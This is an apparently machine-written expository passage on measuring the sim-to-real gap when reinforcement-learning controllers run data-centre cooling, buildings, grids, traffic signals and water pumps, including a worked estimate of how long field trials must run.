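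In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on past records from a working data centre and let it control the air-cooling units there. In 2,000 hours of experiments, it used 14 to 21 percent less energy for cooling and did not break any safety or operating limit. These figures also come from the team that developed the method.

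Data centre cooling is well suited to learning from records because data centres have many sensors and their temperatures respond fairly quickly to changes. Results from cooling are harder to apply to a water utility whose records cover only one pumping routine.

None of these savings measures the sim-to-real gap, because they are relative to the old controller, not to a simulator's prediction. A policy could save 10 percent after its simulator had predicted 30. To measure the gap, the team would have to record the prediction before the trial and calculate it for the trial's weather and workload.

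Many projects never reach a field trial. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* describes a smart-building study whose controller could choose among 2,371,842 combinations of settings for heating, lighting, blinds and windows. The researchers used ten years of weather data from two cities but did not test the controller in a building, because it is hard to find a suitable one with the necessary records. Trials on power grids are also risky, because a controller that switches several breakers without allowing for their real delays can cause a short circuit, a fire or a blackout.

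For traffic signals, Al Rafi and colleagues describe an intermediate step in which researchers connect a commercial signal controller to simulated traffic. This tests the real delays and switching rules, but the drivers are still simulated. They also note that projects aimed at deployment usually combine several remedies at one site and test only the complete system, so even if it works, nobody can tell which remedy made the difference.

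A field trial also has to last long enough to separate the saving from ordinary variation. Suppose a utility's daily electricity use, adjusted for demand, has a standard deviation of 10 percent, and that days are independent. To measure a 9 percent saving with a standard error of half that size, the utility would need about ten days with the new policy and ten with the old one. The largest cost saving Patel and colleagues reported in their switching tests was 0.56 percent. Confirming a saving that small would take about seven years with each policy, and by then the pumps would have worn. The utility would learn more from a one-day test of each pump's flow and power use, which would show whether the simulator has the right pump data for the policy's choice.
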